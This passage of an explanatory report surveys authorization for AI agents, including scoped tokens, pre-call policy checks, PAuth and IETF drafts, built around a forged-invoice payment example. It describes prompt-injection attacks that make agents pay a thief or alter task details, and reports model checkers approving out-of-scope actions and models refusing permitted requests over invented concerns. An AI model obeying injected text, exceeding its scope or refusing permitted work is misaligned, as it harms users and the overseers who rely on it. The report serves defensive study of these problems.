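| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% |

Under the other three conditions, the service executed none of the 2,054 requests that fell outside the permissions, and it never refused a permitted request. However, 405 of the 2,054 failed even with the broad token, so scoping doesn't explain all of the failures. In one case, the model named a calendar that didn't exist.

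The zero follows almost by definition, because a request counts as harmful only if it falls outside the permissions, and a working scope check refuses exactly those requests. Hagverdiyev acknowledges this and presents the separation of the two events as the contribution. The models' behavior after a refusal was less predictable. With the scoped token, Mistral continued safely after 54 percent of refusals and Qwen3 after all of them. "Safely" means that the model made a permitted request or stopped calling tools, so it may still have failed to write the summary.

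### Why key binding and the policy engine added nothing here

Key binding protects against token theft like that in the Salesloft Drift case, but nobody stole a token in this experiment. The agent's own program sent the malicious request and signed it with the genuine key, so the proof was valid. The service refused the request only because of the scope.

Hagverdiyev used a separate set of eight cases to test key binding against the attacks it is meant to stop. The service rejected a stolen token presented without its key, a reused proof and a proof made for a different address.

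The policy engine added no measurable protection because it enforced the same limits on actions and resources as the scoped token, which had already reduced harmful execution to zero. A policy engine can apply richer rules, such as a limit on the number of payments, but this comparison didn't test them. In these local tests, a request typically took 14 to 24 milliseconds with the engine and about 2 milliseconds with the scoped token.

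### How far the experiment reaches

Hagverdiyev repeated the comparison with one model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six AgentDojo tasks, three in banking and three that looked up calendar entries. Under AgentDojo's scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad policy and in none of 24 with a scoped one. But the model completed only 5 of the broad-policy runs and 6 of the scoped ones, and in many of the 48 runs it never reached the malicious text. It completed only 9 of 24 runs even without an attack, so these results are weak evidence about useful agents.

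The main experiment has other limits. The researcher wrote the permissions for every task, so the results depend on already having correct permissions. Nobody checked whether the models' final answers were right. All five models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Hagverdiyev tried two larger hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, and neither selected a request outside the permissions in 487 valid decisions under attack. That is encouraging, but it left the authorization checks with nothing to block. The injected instructions were also simple, such as an order to delete the file the user had asked about.

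### A permitted payment to the wrong account

Suppose the invoice assistant has a scoped token of the kind Hagverdiyev tested. The token only lets it read Marlow Paper's invoices and pay Marlow Paper.

| What the misled model requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete an invoice | Refused: wrong action |
| Read the payroll file | Refused: wrong resource |
| Pay a different supplier | Refused: wrong resource |
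| Pay Marlow 420 euros, using the thief's account number | Allowed |
| Pay Marlow 4,200 euros | Allowed |
| Pay the same invoice twice | Allowed |

The account number and the amount are arguments of a permitted call, and this scope check doesn't examine arguments. The payment to the thief wouldn't count as a compromise under the experiment's definition. Rich Authorization Requests can limit the token to a specific account number and amount, but this helps only if those values don't come from the forged invoice. Preventing the double payment requires checking earlier payments, because the call itself is permitted. Hagverdiyev saw a double payment in an early pilot, where the service accepted a second copy of a legitimate payment.

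*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such attacks parameter manipulation. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, but someone has added a false "Correction" with a different total to the transaction record. The agent selects the right tool and recipient but calculates the wrong amount. In a contrasting example, the injected text makes the agent pay a bill when the user wanted a transfer to savings. A narrow scope can stop the bill payment, but not the inflated dinner transfer.

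Models also seem to be worse at resisting small changes to a task than obvious hijackings. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that keep most of the user's task but change a detail. If the user wants an announcement for a workshop at ten o'clock, a conventional attack might tell the model to print "HACKED" instead. One of these subtler attacks would tell it to write the announcement but give the starting time as eleven.

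Seven models were tested with three attempts per sample, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Every model was more vulnerable to the altered versions, in both language tasks and agent tasks. In the language tasks, attacks that aimed at an incorrect answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than the conventional ones. The success rate rose from 3.2 to 36.7 percent even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection.

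This makes the results for the two hosted models less reassuring. A model that resists an order to delete a file may still accept a plausible new account number, and scoping misses that change too. Gong and colleagues generated their attacks with access to the user's request and a correct answer, so their results may overstate the risk from a forger, who has less information. But anyone who sends an invoice can guess that the agent's task will be to pay it.

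The payment could also be hard to dispute, because the records would show a permitted transfer by the right agent. RUSI's December 2026 commentary *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying, and warns that regulation has not yet caught up.

### A check before every tool call

An access token usually reaches a check only at the service that receives it, and some tools, such as a command on the agent's own machine, may never ask for one. The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, introduced in March, puts a check inside the agent's software instead. It works as follows:

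1. A registry issues the agent a passport, a signed document that lists its capabilities and limits. For example, the agent may make payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day.
2. The model selects a tool. Before the tool runs, the agent's software pauses and sends the call, with its arguments, to a policy engine.
3. The engine checks that the passport is active and includes this capability. It then finds the policy for that kind of action and tests each rule, such as whether the amount exceeds the limit.
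4. If every test succeeds, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal with a reason. A missing policy or an unavailable engine also leads to a refusal by default.
5. The engine signs a record of the decision.

The engine contains no language model, so persuasive text can't change its decision, and the same call always gets the same answer. The hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip. The design also lets the engine refer a call to a person for approval, but the March version didn't implement this.

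Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any payment, 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, but the passport there granted no capabilities and had a limit of zero dollars, so an agent with no payment tool would have done equally well. Participants also chose which level to attack, which further weakens the comparison. Uchibeke founded the company that runs both the contest and the passport service.

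### Fourteen models, with and without the check

A September follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), was much more informative. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models from eight developers. Each model faced the attacker's final message alone and the full series of messages, each with and without the passport check, except for some incomplete runs. At the three middle levels, the policy permitted payments only to certain recipients, so the check had to distinguish them from all others.

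| Middle levels | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tests | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Tests in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Tests in which a payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Payments to a prohibited recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check reduced prohibited payments to zero while refusing only 187 of 25,640 payment calls, so it wasn't blocking payments in general. The models alone also did well, making prohibited payments in about 0.2 percent of tests. Two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of these payments. A bank would still want to stop the remaining 140, and a fixed rule did so for every model without retraining.

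The 25,370 tests in which a payment went through are harder to interpret. At one level, 809 of the 1,293 attack prompts led all fourteen models to request a payment, and the money always went to the approved recipient. The agent's instructions at that level told it to process documented transfers, so many of these payments may have been correct. Uchibeke doesn't try to decide which were, and notes that a permitted payment isn't by itself evidence that the task was legitimate.

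Whether the policy stops the Marlow payment depends on how it identifies recipients. If the approved list contains only the name "Marlow Paper", the policy will allow a call with that name and the thief's account number. A list of account numbers taken from the supplier record would block that call.

The passport also has gaps that a better list wouldn't close. Its first version judges each call separately, so several small payments could add up to a total that nobody had approved. A draft of the next version keeps running totals. The check also works only if the agent's software calls it, so an attacker who controls that software can skip it.

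### When a call returns new powers

A check before the call can't examine something that doesn't exist yet, such as the administrator's credential in Zhu and Wang's example of a rented computer. They designed a second check to examine what the call returns.

They first show why the check before the call can't do this job. Two orders can have the same caller, price, permission and receipt, yet one returns a server with read-only access and the other a server with administrator access. A rule that examines only the transaction has to treat them alike, so it either accepts the dangerous server or rejects the safe one.

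Their design puts a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and the provider:

1. The broker checks that the task permits the order, and reserves the money or quota.
2. It records the order and sends it to the provider.
3. It keeps whatever comes back in quarantine. The agent receives no password or key.
4. It asks the provider what the new resource can actually do, including which account it runs under and which networks it can reach.
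5. It compares these powers with the task's limits, taking into account everything the agent has already acquired. If they fit, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.
6. Each use of the handle needs a single-use permit. The broker checks again at the moment of use, in case something has changed.

Step 5 has to consider all acquisitions together because each may look harmless alone. An agent limited to one helper could register four free ones under different names. It could also acquire the right to read confidential files in one order and the right to publish in another. A refund doesn't solve the problem either, because the credential may still work afterwards.

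Cloud providers already enforce parts of this. Amazon, for example, requires one permission to start a server and another to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want one rule that covers servers, credentials, accounts and new agents.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected it to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started a container without authorization. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and no language model took part, so the results show that the design follows its own rules, but not how often real agents acquire too much power.

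Zhu and Wang examined 32 published data structures from MCP, two commerce protocols, an agent-to-agent protocol and a benchmark of self-replicating AI. None contained all the information that the final check needs, which makes the check difficult to apply in practice. The quarantine also fails if a provider sends a key directly to the agent.

### What each check has to know

Each of these checks needs information that an ordinary access token doesn't contain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes checks on a single call, on the history of calls, and on the resources a call affects and the changes it makes. ZTAC, a system in the last group, identifies the object a call refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then verifies that the operation reaches that same object.

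| Question | Information needed | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Are the arguments right? | A trusted value to compare them with | Marlow's account number in the supplier record |
| Has this already happened? | Earlier calls and their results | Invoice 1187, paid on Monday |
| Where did a value come from? | A record of each value's source | The account number came from an emailed file |
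| What will the call really affect? | The object behind the name | Which supplier "Marlow" refers to in the database |
| What did the call return? | The new resource's actual powers | A rented server runs as an administrator |
| Did the user want this? | The user's original request | "Pay the Marlow invoice" |

The last question is the hardest, because the answer is in ordinary language. *MetaPermit* (2026) shows one way to use that answer. Before each call, a language model receives the user's request, a trusted description of the tool, the call's arguments and earlier tool results. It fills in five attributes, and fixed rules use these to allow or deny the call. Two of the attributes depend only on the user's request, so a forged invoice can't influence them, but the other three may also depend on the call's arguments, which the invoice can influence. The rules are predictable, but some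 of their inputs are a model's judgments about material an attacker may have shaped.

Where the check takes place also matters. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the service. In the Marlow example, the assistant's program has the employee's request and the source of the account number. The payment service has only the token and the call, but every transfer must go through it.

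The company should use both. The assistant's program can track where the account number came from, and the payment service can compare that number with the supplier record without interpreting anyone's intentions. The comparison doesn't work for a new supplier who isn't in the record yet.

A person then has to decide, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a bare "Allow this action?" isn't enough. They want the prompt to show the call's arguments and the sources that influenced the call. For a new supplier, the prompt could show that the account number comes only from an emailed invoice, which gives the employee a reason to phone the supplier before approving the payment.

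## Turning a task into permissions

Each of these checks compares a call with permissions that someone has already written. In the paired-replay experiment, Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand for every task. An employee who tells the assistant "pay the Marlow invoice" doesn't supply those permissions. Someone has to turn that instruction into an amount, a payee, an account number and a limit of one payment before the authorization server can grant precise permissions.

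In the July 2026 AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues call such a task a mission. An agent receives it from a user, a system or another agent, typically in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to map the mission to the access it needs before the agent requests any, but they leave how that step works out of scope. McGuinness argues in *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* that even if agents could find servers, establish trust and delegate perfectly, a generic agent would still face the harder question of which authorization request to make.

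The employee's request names the payee, and "the invoice" implies a single payment. The account number is in the supplier record. The amount may appear only on the invoice, the one document the assistant shouldn't trust.

### Four possible authors

Four parties could plausibly write the `authorization_details` for this payment. They cope differently with a forged account number and with an amount misread as 4,200 euros:

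| Who writes the permission | Thief's account number | 4,200 euros | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Refused, unless the employee copies it from the forgery | Refused | The employee does the assistant's work |
| An administrator, as a template for supplier payments up to 1,000 euros | Refused, if the template requires the account in the supplier record | Refused | Also allows 900 euros, or another supplier |
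| The assistant's own model, after it reads the invoice | Allowed | Allowed | The forgery shapes both the permission and the call |
| A separate planner that sees only the employee's words and trusted records | Refused | Refused, if the employee stated the amount | Can't supply an amount that nobody gave it |

Filling in every field takes an employee as much work as the online banking form. A template avoids that work, but it describes only what the company allows in general. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) calls this access control and distinguishes it from authorization for a particular task. If a company caps payments at $500 and the user says to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499.

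Using the assistant's own model to write the permissions is the most convenient option and the worst one. The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2025), an Internet-Draft, has the agent turn the user's instruction into a structured proposal and send it to the authorization server with signed evidence of the original wording. The server then has the employee's exact words, but it must still determine whether the proposal follows from them. "Pay the Marlow invoice" doesn't specify an account number, so a proposal to pay any account could match it.

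A separate planner works like the program-writing model in CaMeL, which finishes its plan before the system opens any document. The planner could write "420 euros to Marlow Paper, at the account in the supplier record" and let the authorization server fill in the account number. If the employee didn't state the amount, the planner could refer to a purchase order for it. If there is no purchase order, a person has to supply the amount.

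It makes sense for the invoice assistant to combine a template with a planner. The administrator fixes the payment type, the ceiling and the source of account numbers in the template. The planner adds the payee and the amount from the employee's request. Neither the administrator nor the planner reads the invoice.

### PAuth: the service derives the call it expects

When a planner turns a task into permissions, the payment service still has to trust the result. In Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), a design by Sharma and colleagues, the user signs the wording of the task, and each service works out for itself from that wording the exact call it should receive. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance exceeds $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

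1. The agent sends the signed text to both banks. It can't change the text without breaking the signature.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model has no access to outside data, so an attacker's web page or document can't reach it. If the program still breaks the grammar after two retries, Chase authorizes nothing.
3. Ordinary code strips out everything that doesn't affect the transfer. The remainder, called an NL slice (for "natural language"), looks roughly like this:

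```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed envelope, which ties the number to the expression that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 exceeds 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the request.

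A request for $301, or for $300 to somebody else, doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user about that specific transfer.

Sharma and colleagues argue that Rich Authorization Requests can't do this, because every value must be known when the user grants access, and nobody knows a quarter of the balance until Citi reports it. The user would have to approve each call separately. The criticism is fair for tasks with computed amounts, but it hardly matters for a fixed payment of 420 euros.

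PAuth would handle the forged invoice well if the employee wrote "pay Marlow Paper 420 euros, to the account in our supplier record". The payment service would require an account number signed by the supplier database, and the thief's number has no such signature. If the employee wrote "pay the Marlow invoice" instead, a model would have to read the values out of the file. In that case PAuth puts a placeholder in the slice that no actual value can match, so the payment service asks the employee. The assistant can avoid the question by reading the file first and offering a reworded task, with the new values highlighted, for the employee to sign. A misled assistant could include the thief's account number among those values, and PAuth relies on the user to review every task carefully before signing.

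The test, AuthBench, adapts AgentDojo's four sets of tasks and adds a fifth on shopping. It has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. With PAuth, the service stopped all 634 adversarial calls and referred them to the user. With AgentDojo's original wording, 71 of the 100 ordinary tasks finished without a question to the user. After the researchers reworded the other 29 to remove gaps and references to files, all 100 did. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate system for running agents. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks into programs in the main runs, and three other models also produced correct programs on the subsets they were given.

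The figure of 634 is less impressive than it looks, because an exact comparison will stop any altered value once the slice is right. The real test is whether the task is translated into the right slice. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found each one faithful, but those tasks were clearer than most office requests. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the tasks are unambiguous.

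Translation costs each participating service between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. Each service also needs a language model and receives the full text of the task. For older services, a company can run a trusted proxy that checks calls and converts approved ones into ordinary OAuth requests.

### Models that know the permissions

Many developers take the easier route of writing permissions into the model's instructions. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well models respect these permissions, using 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same request, document and tool, and differ only in one fact supplied by the surrounding software. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if a header above the memo states that a verified colleague wrote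 it, and refuse if the header states that an unverified outsider did.

A model gets credit only if it is right on both halves, so one that always obeys and one that always refuses both score zero. Besides the memos from outsiders, the pairs include users who ask for something their session doesn't permit, and verified colleagues whose documents do the same. Ten models took the test, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. These are the average results, in percent of pairs:

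| What the model was told | Both halves right | Acted on both | Acted on neither | Acted only on the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| What the session permits | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

Telling the models the permissions raised the share of forbidden requests they declined from 40 to 86 percent. But they completed only 61 to 63 percent of permitted requests, whatever they were told. In an audit of 500 such failures, the models had refused 22 percent of the requests on the grounds that the data was sensitive, and for another 12 percent they cited a missing permission that the software had never reported.

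Individual models failed in opposite ways. With full information, Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of permitted requests but declined only 32 percent of forbidden ones. Four models, including GPT-5.4, declined at least 98 percent of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of permitted ones. Models also sometimes treated text in a document as a real permission, following a planted false label or grant in 25 of 300 runs.

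Siu and colleagues calculated that if the software around the model blocked every forbidden call, the share of pairs with both halves right would rise to 63 percent. It would go no higher because a check can't make the model attempt a call. For two of the three kinds of scenario, the check is a simple lookup in a list of permissions. For the third, the memos, it would have to identify which text caused the call, which requires tracking data through the model's input.

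The researchers also examined the code of four related agent systems, including OpenClaw. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do, and the researchers found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions. In these systems, the model makes nearly every decision about whether a user may do something, with no information to base it on.

The model runs date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better. Each scenario ran once, and a five-turn limit caused 15 percent of the failures on permitted requests under full information. Still, the assistant may not follow an instruction such as "pay only suppliers on record", so the payment service has to enforce the rule itself.

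### A second model as the approver

Coding agents now often have another model check each action in place of the user, which their makers call auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent ran 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and 244 cases with prompt injections. The operations tasks were deliberately vague. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that only the user's own files may be deleted.

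In the operations tasks, the three checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent of the out-of-scope actions, mainly because they lacked information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output.

The researchers then added a statement of the scope to each request, for instance that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one component. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

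| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The "before" figures come from a repeat of the original decisions, so they differ slightly from the first run.)

Stronger models did not have this effect. With a stronger model, Codex's checker approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77 with the default, and Qwen Code's approved 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's approvals fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The checker also blocked far more permitted actions.

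A command to cancel job 4417 doesn't show whose job it is. Earlier tool outputs can supply such facts, but they helped the checker only when it also had a scope statement to apply. In a common test procedure with several models, showing the checker these outputs left the miss rate at about 60 percent under the original requests, but cut it from 9 to 2 percent with a scope statement.

Scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 complete reruns of the operations tasks, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent.

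This is the best evidence so far that writing permissions down is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how to write them. Yang and colleagues tested only complete, correct statements, which they took from the benchmark's answer key. All the out-of-scope actions came from innocent requests, with no attacker trying to fool the checker.

A checker model still uses judgment even when it is given the rule, so it has leeway that a payment service comparing two account numbers does not. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as low authorization and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

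### Asking the employee through CIBA

Some decisions need a person, such as the first payment to a new supplier. AIMS suggests CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) for these, and the protocol works as follows:

1. The assistant's program authenticates to the authorization server and asks for access on behalf of a named employee. The request can carry `authorization_details` and a short message to display, such as "Invoice 1187".
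2. The server works out which employee this is and returns a request identifier and an expiry time. It doesn't issue a token yet.
3. The server contacts the employee on a device it already associates with them, usually a phone. The employee proves their identity there and approves or refuses.
4. The assistant's program checks back at intervals with the request identifier. In other versions of the protocol, the server notifies the program or delivers the token itself.
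5. If the employee approved, the program receives an access token. If the employee refused or the request expired, it receives an error.

The employee doesn't need to have a browser session open or be in the office. A click in the assistant's own window skips the third step, so a compromised assistant could fake the click. Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to turn any such click into a request to the authorization server, for example through CIBA, before accessing a protected service.

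The phone screen is useful only if it describes the payment accurately. The assistant writes the short message, so a misled assistant could describe a payment to a thief as "Marlow, 420 euros". The server should build the screen from the `authorization_details`, which the payment service will later enforce, and warn the employee if the account number differs from the one in the supplier record.

Rosomakho (2026) proposes that the service describe the operation instead. The payment service would answer the assistant's call with a challenge that specifies what needs approval. The assistant would pass the challenge to the authorization server, which would validate it, obtain the approval and issue a token for that transaction only. The approver could be the employee, a manager or an automated policy. This suits approvals in the middle of a task better than CIBA does, because the service determines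 whether approval is needed when the call arrives. It also guarantees that the approver sees the payment the service is about to make. However, if the assistant's call contained a thief's account number, the challenge would repeat it, as would the ready-made objects in Zehavi's proposal.

An approval shouldn't override every other rule. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN work treats approval as one input to a policy decision that the system makes again when it enforces the policy. The employee's tap on the phone would satisfy the rule that a person must approve a new supplier, but the payment could still fail a sanctions check.

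### How many questions people will answer

Having to approve every call would wear out an employee. In AuthBench, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Some of those calls contain intermediate values that the user never mentioned, such as an account balance checked before a payment. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically verify so many calls and will switch on automatic approval, but they counted calls and didn't observe any users. Yang and colleagues measured how well automated checkers replace the user's approval, but not how carefully people approve or how often an agent would have to ask for clarification. Three widely used products have an auto mode, which suggests that the burden is real, but these studies have no figures on how quickly people's attention declines with repeated prompts.

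The screen at the start of a connection has a related problem, because agents tend to request everything they might ever need. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) describes one response. Developers can mark some scopes as optional, and users can decline them and still connect. An employee could let the assistant read invoices but not edit supplier records. This gives people a real choice, but it also gives them a longer screen to read.

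PAuth requires a single signature for the whole task, which uses someone's attention better than five questions about its parts. The invoice assistant could go further and request approval only for decisions that a rule can't settle. It wouldn't need to ask about a payment to a known supplier if the account number matches and the employee stated the amount.

### Intent in the request itself

Several Internet-Drafts propose sending the user's purpose along with the request for access. In *OAuth Mission* (McGuinness, 2026), the client submits a "mission intent" to the authorization server. In the shorter *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), the intent describes the task, `authorization_details` express the authority the user approved for it, and each token carries a reference to the mission. The authorization server keeps the approved mission as a record with its own lifecycle.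 The company could close the Marlow mission once the payment went through, and the server would stop issuing tokens under it.

The record starts as a proposal, which *Mission-Bound OAuth* allows to come from a prompt, a structured request or the descriptions of MCP tools. This leaves the original problem of who writes the record, but adds a defined point for reviewing it. McGuinness has also argued against the idea because it may give the authorization server too much work, since the server would have to govern missions, track their state and keep a ledger of them. A separate service could do that and leave OAuth to issue tokens.

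Another IETF draft puts a checkpoint near the user. This "admission point" identifies the application or agent that produced an intent, applies a policy, gets consent where necessary and signs an assertion. The service that carries out the action verifies the assertion first. *Who authorizes the request*, a set of IETF slides on the proposal, argues that the checkpoint captures consent where it can still be verified.

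The objection to all of these is that a service can't verify intent. It can verify that the employee signed the words "pay the Marlow invoice", that a checkpoint admitted them or that an authorization server approved a mission. None of this establishes that the words meant a payment to account DE02…. The IETF draft *Authorization use cases* (August 2026) separates three layers: the intent, which is a goal such as booking a flight to Hawaii; the grant, which is what the agent may do in principle; and the evidence of what it did. A signed intent is valuable to an auditor after a wrong payment, but to stop the payment, the service needs concrete terms to compare with the call, or it has to interpret the task itself, as in PAuth.

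The proposals are far from becoming standards. In June 2026, George Fletcher told the OAuth working group that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months, more than one person could read. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), another participant complained of many solutions without an agreed problem, and the chair asked for evidence that people intended to deploy them. The IETF (2026) lists Rosomakho's challenge and an analysis of gaps in agent authorization among the agenda materials for the group's July session. By the autumn, the group was holding extra meetings on agents and other changes to OAuth, but Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

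Sending intent to services also reduces users' privacy, most of all in PAuth, the design that uses intent most effectively, because a service must see the task to check calls against it. The traveler with the secret job interview would have to send the airline the whole request or learn to leave the interview out.
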